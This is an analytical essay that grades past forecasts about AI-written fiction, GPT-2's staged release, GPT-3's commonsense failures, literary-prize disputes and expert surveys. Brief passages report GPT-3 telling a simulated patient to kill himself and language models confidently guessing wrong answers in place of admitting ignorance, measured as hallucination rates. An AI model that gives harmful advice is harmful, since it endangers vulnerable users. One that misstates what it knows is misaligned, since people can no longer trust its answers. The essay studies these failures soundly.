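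A neural network wrote the script of the short film *Sunspring* (2016) after learning to predict the next letter in dozens of science-fiction screenplays. CBS News' *Movie written by artificial intelligence is strange and hilarious* reports that people supplied the title, an opening scene and a future in which unemployed young people must sell their blood. Ars Technica mentions only one change to the finished script, the renaming of one of two characters called H. But the cast and director had to make sense of the script. The actors played the disjointed lines as a love triangle, although nothing in the script required one. One stage direction had a man standing in the stars and sitting on the floor at the same time, and the director filmed it as a dream.

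*Sunspring* reached the top ten of a London contest with hundreds of entries, but the judges were rating the film rather than its script. A company that serves screenwriters, writing in HuffPost, called the script "nearly incoherent gibberish" and concluded that AI would never do what a living screenwriter can, "at least not in this lifetime".

People made far more of the choices in *Harry Potter and the Portrait of What Looked Like a Large Pile of Ash* (2017). Botnik Studios built a keyboard that suggested words based on the seven Harry Potter novels, with separate versions for narration and dialogue. According to Slashdot's *Predictive Keyboard Tries To Write a New Harry Potter Chapter*, team members used it to compose lines and pitched the best ones in a chat room, and editors assembled these into a chapter. But Crockett's *Everyone is obsessed with this hilarious Harry Potter story* told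 readers that a bot had written all of it. She took the absurd result as a sign that bestselling authors were safe "for some time yet", although the team had selected lines partly for their absurdity.

### Ten tries for the unicorns

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well.

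When GPT-2 continues a text, the software picks each word at random from the few with the highest probabilities. If "horse" has a probability of 0.5 and "unicorn" 0.3, and the software keeps only these two, it rescales them to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and draws one. Because the draws are random, the same opening leads to a different story each time, and a person can run the program repeatedly and keep the best story.

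The most famous sample began with two human-written sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a nine-paragraph news report, quoting a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. This took ten tries. OpenAI printed the number of tries beside each of the eight stories and articles it showed. Three took one try, one took two, and the others took 5, 10, 25 and 25, for a total of 70.

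If each try has a probability p of giving a good text, the chance of getting at least one good text in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that writes well one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of producing something good within ten tries, and a 93 percent chance within 25. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects and less often on technical ones. OpenAI was more open than most makers of demonstrations because it gave the number of tries. But it admitted in a footnote that it had also chosen which samples to show, and it did not say how many other openings it had tested.

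Even the chosen samples had obvious flaws. Sarah Constantin pointed out in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that the report names the unicorns after their distinctive horn and then gives them four horns. GPT-2 also continued a battle scene in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, writing in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, admired how it brought in the right characters and ended with speeches about bravery, but he called the details "a mess" because the story was inconsistent about whether there was one magic ring or two. Unlike *Sunspring*, which often stopped making sense within a sentence, GPT-2 made a new kind of mistake, writing sentences that mostly made sense but contradicted one another.

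### "Too dangerous to make public"

OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, with less than a tenth as many weights as the full model, and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

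Headline writers called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though the announcement had not. *Wired* wrote of "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web explained that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time, so the reports appeared together. It suggested a more accurate headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the talk of danger "overwrought" but was impressed by the text. She compared an older text generator to a dripping faucet and GPT-2 to Niagara Falls.

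### An ordinary step or a step towards general ability

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought GPT-2 was good work but not surprising. OpenAI had applied standard tools to a new data set, and he expected that dozens of other groups could have done something similar within a month or two. He argued that withholding the model would make sense only if OpenAI had something those groups lacked. Lipton did not dismiss the danger. In 2015 he had trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. A reader objected that OpenAI had expected others to replicate the model and only wanted to gain time for discussion. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start that discussion.

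He was right that others could do the same. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

Alexander was more interested in where the method might lead. He argued that a program cannot predict language well without learning something about the world. For example, it can better continue an essay on the causes of the American Civil War if it has learned roughly what the war was about. A researcher wrote to him that GPT-2 only blended the internet into a slurry. Alexander replied in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" that people do this too, and that "the difference is how finely we blend it" (read aloud on the SSC Podcast, 2019).

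Alexander illustrated this with plagiarism. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and a still better one changes the whole structure. Someone who understands the idea well enough to put it entirely in their own words is no longer plagiarising. Alexander placed GPT-2 on the same scale as people, but lower.

The best evidence for Alexander's view was GPT-2's performance on tasks other than writing fiction. Without specific training, it could answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, though far less well than specialised systems. It also got 71 percent of Winograd's pronoun questions right, against a previous record of 64 percent. Alexander's comparison with the brain was weaker. He suggested that GPT-2's stories resembled dreams because it worked like a dreaming brain, but admitted that he did not understand the theory of dreaming he was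 citing.

Lipton and Alexander disagreed less than it seems. Lipton was judging how much GPT-2 added to existing research, and he wrote that it was a step in a direction the whole field was already taking. Alexander was asking what that research would lead to. It led to GPT-3 a year later and to the general-purpose models of 2026, so GPT-2 was both ordinary research and an early sign of much larger advances.

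OpenAI had predicted, correctly, that performance on tasks the model had not been trained on would improve with more data and computing power. That autumn its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave a version of this prediction that is too vague to grade, saying that with enough of both, GPT-2 would "do amazing things". The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* quotes the remark at its start.

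### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied how people might misuse the models.

Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so they were not typical outputs. In a later survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another OpenAI partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

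OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a practical one would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. At lower accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when machine-written text is rare. If one online comment in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, then among 10,000 comments it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 that people wrote.

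OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The people involved showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to media attention after the first announcement, so OpenAI's warnings may have briefly created some of the interest it feared. They concluded that less skilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but they could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

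This does not prove that holding the model back was unnecessary, since the full version was not available during most of the monitoring. But OpenAI has never had to withdraw it, and the danger came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its newer models, though none gained much of an audience by using them. OpenAI was therefore right about how people would misuse language models but worried too early, and the headlines were wrong about GPT-2 itself.

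### Blind tests against trained writers

To judge whether machines can write good fiction, readers need to compare human and machine texts without knowing which is which. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports such a test. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers from leading American graduate writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The judges, 28 trained writers and 131 ordinary readers, compared the passages in pairs.

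The researchers tried two ways of using AI. In the first, they gave the models instructions and examples of the author's work. In the second, they trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report the results as percentages in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*

| AI method | Trained writers' preference |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions and examples | Human text in 82.7% of comparisons |
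| Further training on the author's complete works | AI text in 62% of comparisons |

Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing with either method. Whether AI wrote as well as professionals therefore depended on who judged and how the researchers had prepared the model. The median cost of the extra training and the writing was only $81 per author.

Imitating a known author suits a model trained on all of that author's books, but it does not show whether the model could invent its own style. A 450-word passage is also too short to test whether a plot is coherent, which is where GPT-2 failed most clearly. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they do not confirm each other. Still, the human competitors were trained writers, and nobody in 2019 would have expected experts to prefer a machine's literary prose to theirs. HuffPost's forecast about screenwriters remains unresolved because it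 concerns whole screenplays.

### Literary prizes

Prizes are weaker evidence than blind tests because judges usually see only the finished work, and people may have written most of it. In 2021 a collection made with GPT-2 won a Slovak prize for the year's best original poetry book. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that two people trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. In 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important. Smithsonian then reported her estimate that about 5 percent of her novel came straight from ChatGPT. She later lowered the estimate to about one page of 143, containing an AI character's replies.

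AI use has become more common among entries to the Hoshi award. In 2016, the award had 11 entries made with the help of computer programs. Yu reports that the organisers received 2,107 entries for the 2026 award and counted 491 of them, or 23 percent, as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI somewhere in the process.

But the three winners used AI very differently. The top prize-winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another said that working with it felt more like choosing than writing. The third started from material by ChatGPT, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and changed the ending. Because all three count as AI-assisted, the figure shows that authors use AI but doesn't show that AI can write a prize-winning story alone.

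Prizes for which authors are not expected to use AI have led to accusations that are hard to prove or disprove. In May 2026 critics accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". A result from the detector Pangram supported the accusation. Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the Commonwealth Foundation looked into the accusation and rejected it. The foundation then gave Nazir the overall prize. *Granta*, which had published the regional winners every year, stopped entering partnerships in which it has no editorial control.

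In October, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza faced a similar accusation after winning the Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter". Yu reports that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. Kundizeza rejected the accusation, saying he had based the story on his family's experiences. The organisers began a review but had published no finding by 21 October. Zessnik (2026) reported the case in *Nächster Vorfall* under a headline that already presented the story as AI-generated.

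Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objected that both accusations relied heavily on Pangram, and that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The research he cites on bias dates from 2023 and tested older detectors, so it does not show that Pangram has the same bias. But Pangram's reliability on literary fiction is uncertain. Someone ran it on every Commonwealth winner since 2012, about 75 stories at five a year, and it flagged stories by Nazir and two other writers. If it wrongly flags one human text in 100,000, the rate cited in the study of American newspapers, even one false alarm among 75 stories would be very unlikely. At the 1.8 percent that Graphite measured on web articles, one or two would be normal, but neither rate comes from short stories.

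A detector's failure to flag a text doesn't prove that a person wrote it, either. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the best detectors flagged 97 percent of the passages that models wrote from instructions and examples, but only 3 percent of those from the version trained on an author's books. A new French award, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, avoids the problem by accepting only fiction written by a language model. Entrants must submit their prompts to show that a machine wrote the work.

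| Claim | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Quality** | | |
| Smithsonian, 2016: an AI-written novella almost won a literary prize | Wrong | Wrong |
| HuffPost, 2016: AI will not match a living screenwriter in this lifetime | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Crockett, 2017: bestselling authors are safe for some time yet | Right | Right |
| **Misuse** | | |
| *Wired*, 2019: GPT-2 is too dangerous to make public | Wrong | Wrong |
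| OpenAI, 2019: people will use such models for disinformation and spam, soon enough to justify holding GPT-2 back | Right in direction, wrong in date | Right in direction, wrong in date |
| **Method** | | |
| Lipton, 2019: GPT-2 is an ordinary step that other groups could soon match | Right | Right |
| Alexander, in SSC Podcast, 2019: GPT-2 is a step towards general intelligence | Right | Right |
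| OpenAI, 2019: more data and computing power will improve performance on untrained tasks | Right | Right |
| Sutskever, in The Gradient, 2019: with enough of both, GPT-2 will do amazing things | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |

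## GPT-3 and the claim that it understood nothing (2020)

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020 and began giving selected people access in July. Like GPT-2, the model predicted the next piece of text, but it had 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, the philosopher David Chalmers called it basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but also one of "the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced".

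### Doing a task from a few examples

GPT-2 had managed some tasks without special training, mostly badly. GPT-3 did more of them, and often did them better when the user began with a few examples. If someone types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth. The program in effect looks for an answer y to a new question x with a high value of

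P(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

where x₁ to xₖ are the example questions and y₁ to yₖ their answers. Retraining would change the weights, and so the function P itself. Examples in the prompt change only what P depends on, and the weights stay as they were.

Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, notes that GPT-3's makers listed translation, unscrambling words, using a new word in a sentence and three-digit arithmetic among the things it could do from a typed prompt. Anyone who could type could give GPT-3 a new task in a minute, without rebuilding or retraining it, so it was not a narrow system, although it did many tasks poorly. Sceptics could therefore no longer object that the system did only one thing, as they could with AlphaGo and Duplex, and had to argue instead that it did many things without understanding any of them.

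### Excitement and warnings

One early user tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quoted him but said the model would not bring true intelligence any closer. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the hype "way too much" and said GPT-3 still made very silly mistakes. Ferrucci had given a similar warning about Watson, but only in private.

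Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was harsher. In October he wrote that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models, according to Futurism's *Fatal Error*. He cited a test by the medical company Nabla, in which GPT-3 told a simulated patient that he should kill himself. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reports that LeCun thought other approaches made better dialogue systems. He said that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like trying to reach the moon with high-altitude aeroplanes.

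In September the *Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" In a note at the end, the editors explained that the newspaper had written the instructions and an introduction for GPT-3 to continue. GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the editors had taken the best parts of each, cut some lines and rearranged others. They said this took less time than editing many human writers. The note described the work fairly but contradicted the headline, and readers could not judge from the published piece how good any one of the eight essays had been.

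### Death by grape juice

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had criticised Duplex two years earlier, published the best-known attack on GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review in August. *GPT-3, Bloviator* presents six short stories for GPT-3 to finish. In the first, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You have a cold and can't smell it, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

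Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell it mixed with cranberry. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had produced a sentence that often follows phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it", without determining whether the mixture was dangerous. One could reply that the story is written like a poisoning, so a program trained to continue text should continue it as one.

Marcus and Davis (2020) published their full results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which contains better evidence for their explanation than the essay does. They had tried the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. When GPT-3 was set to always give its most probable continuation, the drinker went to hospital in all three versions and died only in the grape juice version. A program that was only following the conventions of a poisoning story should at least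 have made bleach as deadly as grape juice.

GPT-3 answered correctly when Marcus and Davis rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures. An optimist could conclude that it had the knowledge and that the original wording had failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument that the model was unreliable, since a user who has to know the answer to recognise a good prompt gains little from asking, but it is a weaker argument about what the model had learned.

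### What the tally can show

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. The published set has 157 tests, based on about 80 distinct questions, most of which he ran at two settings. Marcus and Davis judged 71 answers reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped.

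That number matters a great deal. If they had written 160 questions and dropped 80 that GPT-3 would have answered well, and it got 45 percent of the remaining 80 right, its success rate on all 160 would have been (80 + 36)/160, or about 73 percent.

The essay printed only failures, apart from the reworded juice question. For at least two of its six stories, GPT-3 had given an acceptable answer at the other setting. Asked how to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, GPT-3 once suggested sawing a door in half and once suggested taking the table apart, and the essay quotes only the first answer. This is cherry-picking, but of failures rather than the successes a company would show. Marcus and Davis did link to every result so that anyone can check, which very few makers of demonstrations have done.

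### Questions that have no answer

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, had tested GPT-3 in July for *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used OpenAI's standard prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, and then added his own questions. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It got four out of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. It wrote a line of code to reverse a list, but put the numbers in the wrong order when asked to reverse a list itself.

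GPT-3 did worst on questions that made no sense. It said that a foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker noted that this was a reasonable guess, since she had claims in North America at the time, but the right response was that there was no president.

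Lacker pointed out that his prompt had no examples of nonsense questions, and that other users had found prompts that helped. In 2022, after Hofstadter had made a similar complaint, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* described a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real". With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, but it also rejected a sensible question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, and its response to the Spooner question fits that suspicion.

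### The same questions two years later

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave the essay's six stories to a newer version of GPT-3. This time GPT-3 had the drinker take a sip to see whether grape juice spoiled the taste, and had the hosts take the legs off their table. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six, counting four clear successes and giving half a point for a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit. He also tried nine questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strict the grading was.

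The prompt still made a large difference. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that in 2020 the original GPT-3 answered Marcus's older questions well when a user began the prompt by describing a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered correctly even when the questions were silly.

Within days, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, had run 80 of their questions again.

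| Version of GPT-3 | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They objected that Alexander had tested only questions GPT-3 had failed before, so he could find improvement but not decline. They had found some decline. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

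The objection is sound. GPT-3's answers varied from run to run, and if each failed question had a 45 percent chance of going right on another try, an unchanged program would get at least four of six right about a quarter of the time. The 45 percent figure is generous, since the failed questions were probably harder than average. But the critics' own comparison is also weak evidence, because with 40 successes in 80 tests, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 39 to 61 percent. The critics also noted that the mistakes had become much less bizarre, but their strict grading hides this change. In their new run, for example, GPT-3 said the mixed juice wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, and they marked this as flawed.

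Marcus conceded that some examples no longer worked, but in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he saw "zero qualitative change". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find many.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, correctly answered all 15 questions in Alexander's article. Marcus wrote that there was "zero doubt" it was better than GPT-3, but complained that it could not reliably find the third word in a sentence. Readers suggested that this was partly because language models process text in pieces that don't match letters, which makes it a different sort of weakness from not knowing what grape juice is.

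### Had the models seen the answers?

By 2023 these questions were famous, and a model may do well on a famous question because the answer was in its training text. One reader of the GPT-4 results strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them in the training data on purpose. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had already raised the suspicion that workers hired by OpenAI were correcting published failures by hand, after a question that once produced nonsense began to get the same sensible answer every time. Marcus noted that outsiders could not check because the training data was secret.

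The articles that quoted GPT-3's bad answers also gave better ones. Marcus and Davis explained how to move the table, and Alexander printed the newer model's correct answers with ticks beside them. Another reader thought the articles gave none, and so doubted that merely collecting text from the web would help.

The better reply is to ask new questions of the same kind. For each question in the GPT-2 set, Alexander tried a similar one of his own, and he concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples. A reader who reworded "a couple" of the questions for GPT-4 found that it did just as well. These checks were small and informal, and nobody recorded them as carefully as Marcus and Davis recorded theirs.

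New questions could also reveal new failures. In 2022 Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and its step-by-step answer concluded that this would take nine months. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) collects other failures from that summer, "somewhat cherry-picked" by his own account. He left out Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles once meant to replace the Turing test, because he was confident GPT-3 would do well on them. His later tests suggest that he thought other subjects were worth searching for failures. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists commonsense questions in 2020 and 2022, and mathematics and science problems for GPT-4 and its successor in 2023 and 2024.

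### The argument over scale

Marcus and Davis concluded from GPT-3's failures that more data would make models more fluent but not trustworthy. They wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", but the hundredfold increase was in the number of weights. The data had grown roughly elevenfold, from about 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to the 450 gigabytes their essay gives for GPT-3.

Alexander thought it odd to conclude from these failures that a larger model could never reason. He compared GPT-2's roughly one billion weights and GPT-3's hundred billion with 100 trillion for the brain, a figure he admitted was an irresponsible guess. By that comparison, GPT-2 was a hundred thousand times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. His argument depends only on each model having solved more problems than the last,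 and on Marcus being unable to name a kind of problem that no later model would solve, so it would hold without the brain figure. Alexander did not claim that scale would be enough, and said he was close to 50-50 on his own theory of why it might be.

Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had called the failures evidence, never proof. He put the chance that human-level AI would need a fundamentally new approach at 90 percent, while Alexander's figures implied 60. Marcus put the chance that it would need symbol manipulation, meaning the use of explicit rules and statements like those in older AI, at 80 percent, while Alexander's figures implied 34. The Brier scores for that second question will be 0.04 for Marcus and 0.44 for Alexander if symbol manipulation proves necessary, and 0.64 and 0.12 if it doesn't.

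Neither Alexander nor Marcus can collect on their bet yet, and they may never agree on who won. By August 2023 Davis and Scott Aaronson were testing GPT-4 with software that let it run programs and consult the mathematics system Wolfram Alpha. Alexander could count such software as tools that a language model uses, while Marcus could count it as half of a hybrid system. Marcus promised to post a video admitting error if a model "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. No company has made GPT-3 bigger without also changing it in other ways, so Marcus can say that no model has met his condition.

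Alexander called the version he tested in 2022 bigger, but OpenAI had also trained it further on answers that people had written or rated highly. Later reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning. The improvements since 2020 therefore don't show what size alone would have achieved, but they do show that language models could overcome the failures in the essay without anyone giving them rules about juice and doorways. In LeCun's comparison, the additions could count as either a bigger aeroplane or a rocket, depending on how those terms are defined.

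Two of Alexander's forecasts are easier to judge. He gave a 97 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and Marcus came close to admitting this nine months later. He gave a 66 percent chance that by then there would be one that made few embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, and suggested testing it against a ten-year-old. The leading models of 2026 would easily outscore a ten-year-old on questions like these.

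### What "understanding" was supposed to mean

John Etchemendy, a philosopher who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), interviewed Oren Etzioni for the institute's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Etzioni said the answer was "resoundingly no" to the question of whether GPT-3 could understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old. In his view, a program that only estimates the probability of the next word is not really reading.

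Etchemendy estimated that GPT-3 had trained on 57 billion times as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, and took its mistakes after so much text as a sign that the approach was wrong. But he had put the training text at 570 billion megabytes when it was hundreds of gigabytes, so the true ratio is closer to a few hundred. People still learn from far less text, and Etzioni observed that a child can start using a word after hearing it once. This shows that people and GPT-3 learn differently, but it doesn't prove that GPT-3's way of learning can't lead to understanding. Etzioni remarked that a Boeing 747 is not like a bird either, and left the question open.

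He also said that before any small talk with a machine, he would test it with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, including the essay. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics, without the essay.

Marcus and Davis offered no such test. They wrote that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", and when later models answered their questions, Marcus called the answers richer parroting of larger collections of text. If right answers to new questions can always count as parroting, no performance can refute the claim. Alexander put the same kind of questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent against GPT-3's 63. One child is weak evidence, but few people would conclude from her wrong answers that she had no understanding of the world.

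### Guessing in 2026

Summers-Stay had compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) described GPT-3's output as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This criticism has held up better than the one about juice.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is

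h = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent on its AA-Omniscience test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

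These figures cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Its share of wrong answers across all questions is (1 − a) × h, where a is the fraction it answers correctly. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the rest is wrong on about 6 percent of all questions. One that answers 40 percent correctly and gives wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest is wrong on about 7 percent. But the first model gives its user far less warning when a question is beyond its knowledge, a problem Lacker had noticed when GPT-3 named a president for 1600.

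Artificial Analysis's rates range from 4 to 59 percent, which suggests that the habit isn't inherent to language models. All four are large general-purpose models that the company tested in the autumn of 2026, and the two from Google usually decline to answer when they don't know. Marcus and Davis were right that fluency doesn't show whether an answer is true, and their advice not to rely on it still holds for some of the best models of 2026.

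| Claim made in 2020, unless dated otherwise | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model** | | |
| Marcus and Davis: GPT-3 is not a reliable interpreter of the world | Right | Right |
| LeCun, in The Next Web: GPT-3 is not very good at dialogue | Right | Right |
| Altman: the hype about GPT-3 is way too much | Right | Right |
| The *Guardian*'s headline: a robot wrote the entire article | Wrong | Wrong |
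| **More scale** | | |
| Marcus and Davis: more data brings fluency, not trustworthy intelligence | Wrong on common sense, right on trust | Wrong on common sense, partly right on trust |
| LeCun, in The Next Web: scaling up language models will not lead to intelligent machines | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |
| Alexander, 2022: by 2030 a language model will make few embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | Not yet due | Right |
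| **Understanding** | | |
| Marcus and Davis: GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing more | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |
| Etzioni, in Stanford HAI: GPT-3 does not understand a sentence as a ten-year-old does | Right | Right |

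## Forecasts with dates and probabilities: the 2016 researcher survey and Rodney Brooks's list

Few people who judged GPT-3 or the earlier demonstrations gave a date, and fewer gave a probability. The largest set of exceptions comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a survey sent to 1,634 machine-learning researchers who had published at two of the field's leading conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Their ten-year forecasts therefore came due in the middle of 2026.

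### The same question asked two ways

The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, writing a history essay or winning at poker. Each researcher got four at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each milestone. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore count as feasible before anyone has reached it.

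Some researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while the others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should agree, but the medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are often far apart.

| Milestone | Years until an even chance | Chance within ten years |
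| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone banking as good as a human's | 6 | 40% |
| High-school history essay with high grades | 7 | 25% |
| Beating the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 8.5 | 10% |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Song that passes for a particular artist's | 10 | 60% |

One group gave an essay-writing program a 50% chance of existing by 2023, while the other gave it a 25% chance by 2026. AI Impacts concluded that people consistently forecast later dates when asked for probabilities, but the last row of the table is an exception.

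The gap was widest for the most ambitious questions. On average, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation within 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The survey took about 12 minutes to complete, and many of the answers were probably rough guesses.

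### Ten milestones by 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities before any of the ten-year forecasts were due, using the answers of the researchers who had given years. He used their forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work. He judged that by February 2023 AI had publicly reached ten of the 32 milestones, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities.

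Levermore then calculated the Brier score, or average squared gap. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability the researchers had given. If they gave 10 percent at three years and 50 percent at ten, he used 10 percent. Six milestones with a forecast of 10 percent came true, which cost 0.81 each. Seven had a forecast of 50 percent, which costs 0.25 whatever happens. The other 19 cost 0.01 each:

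(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21

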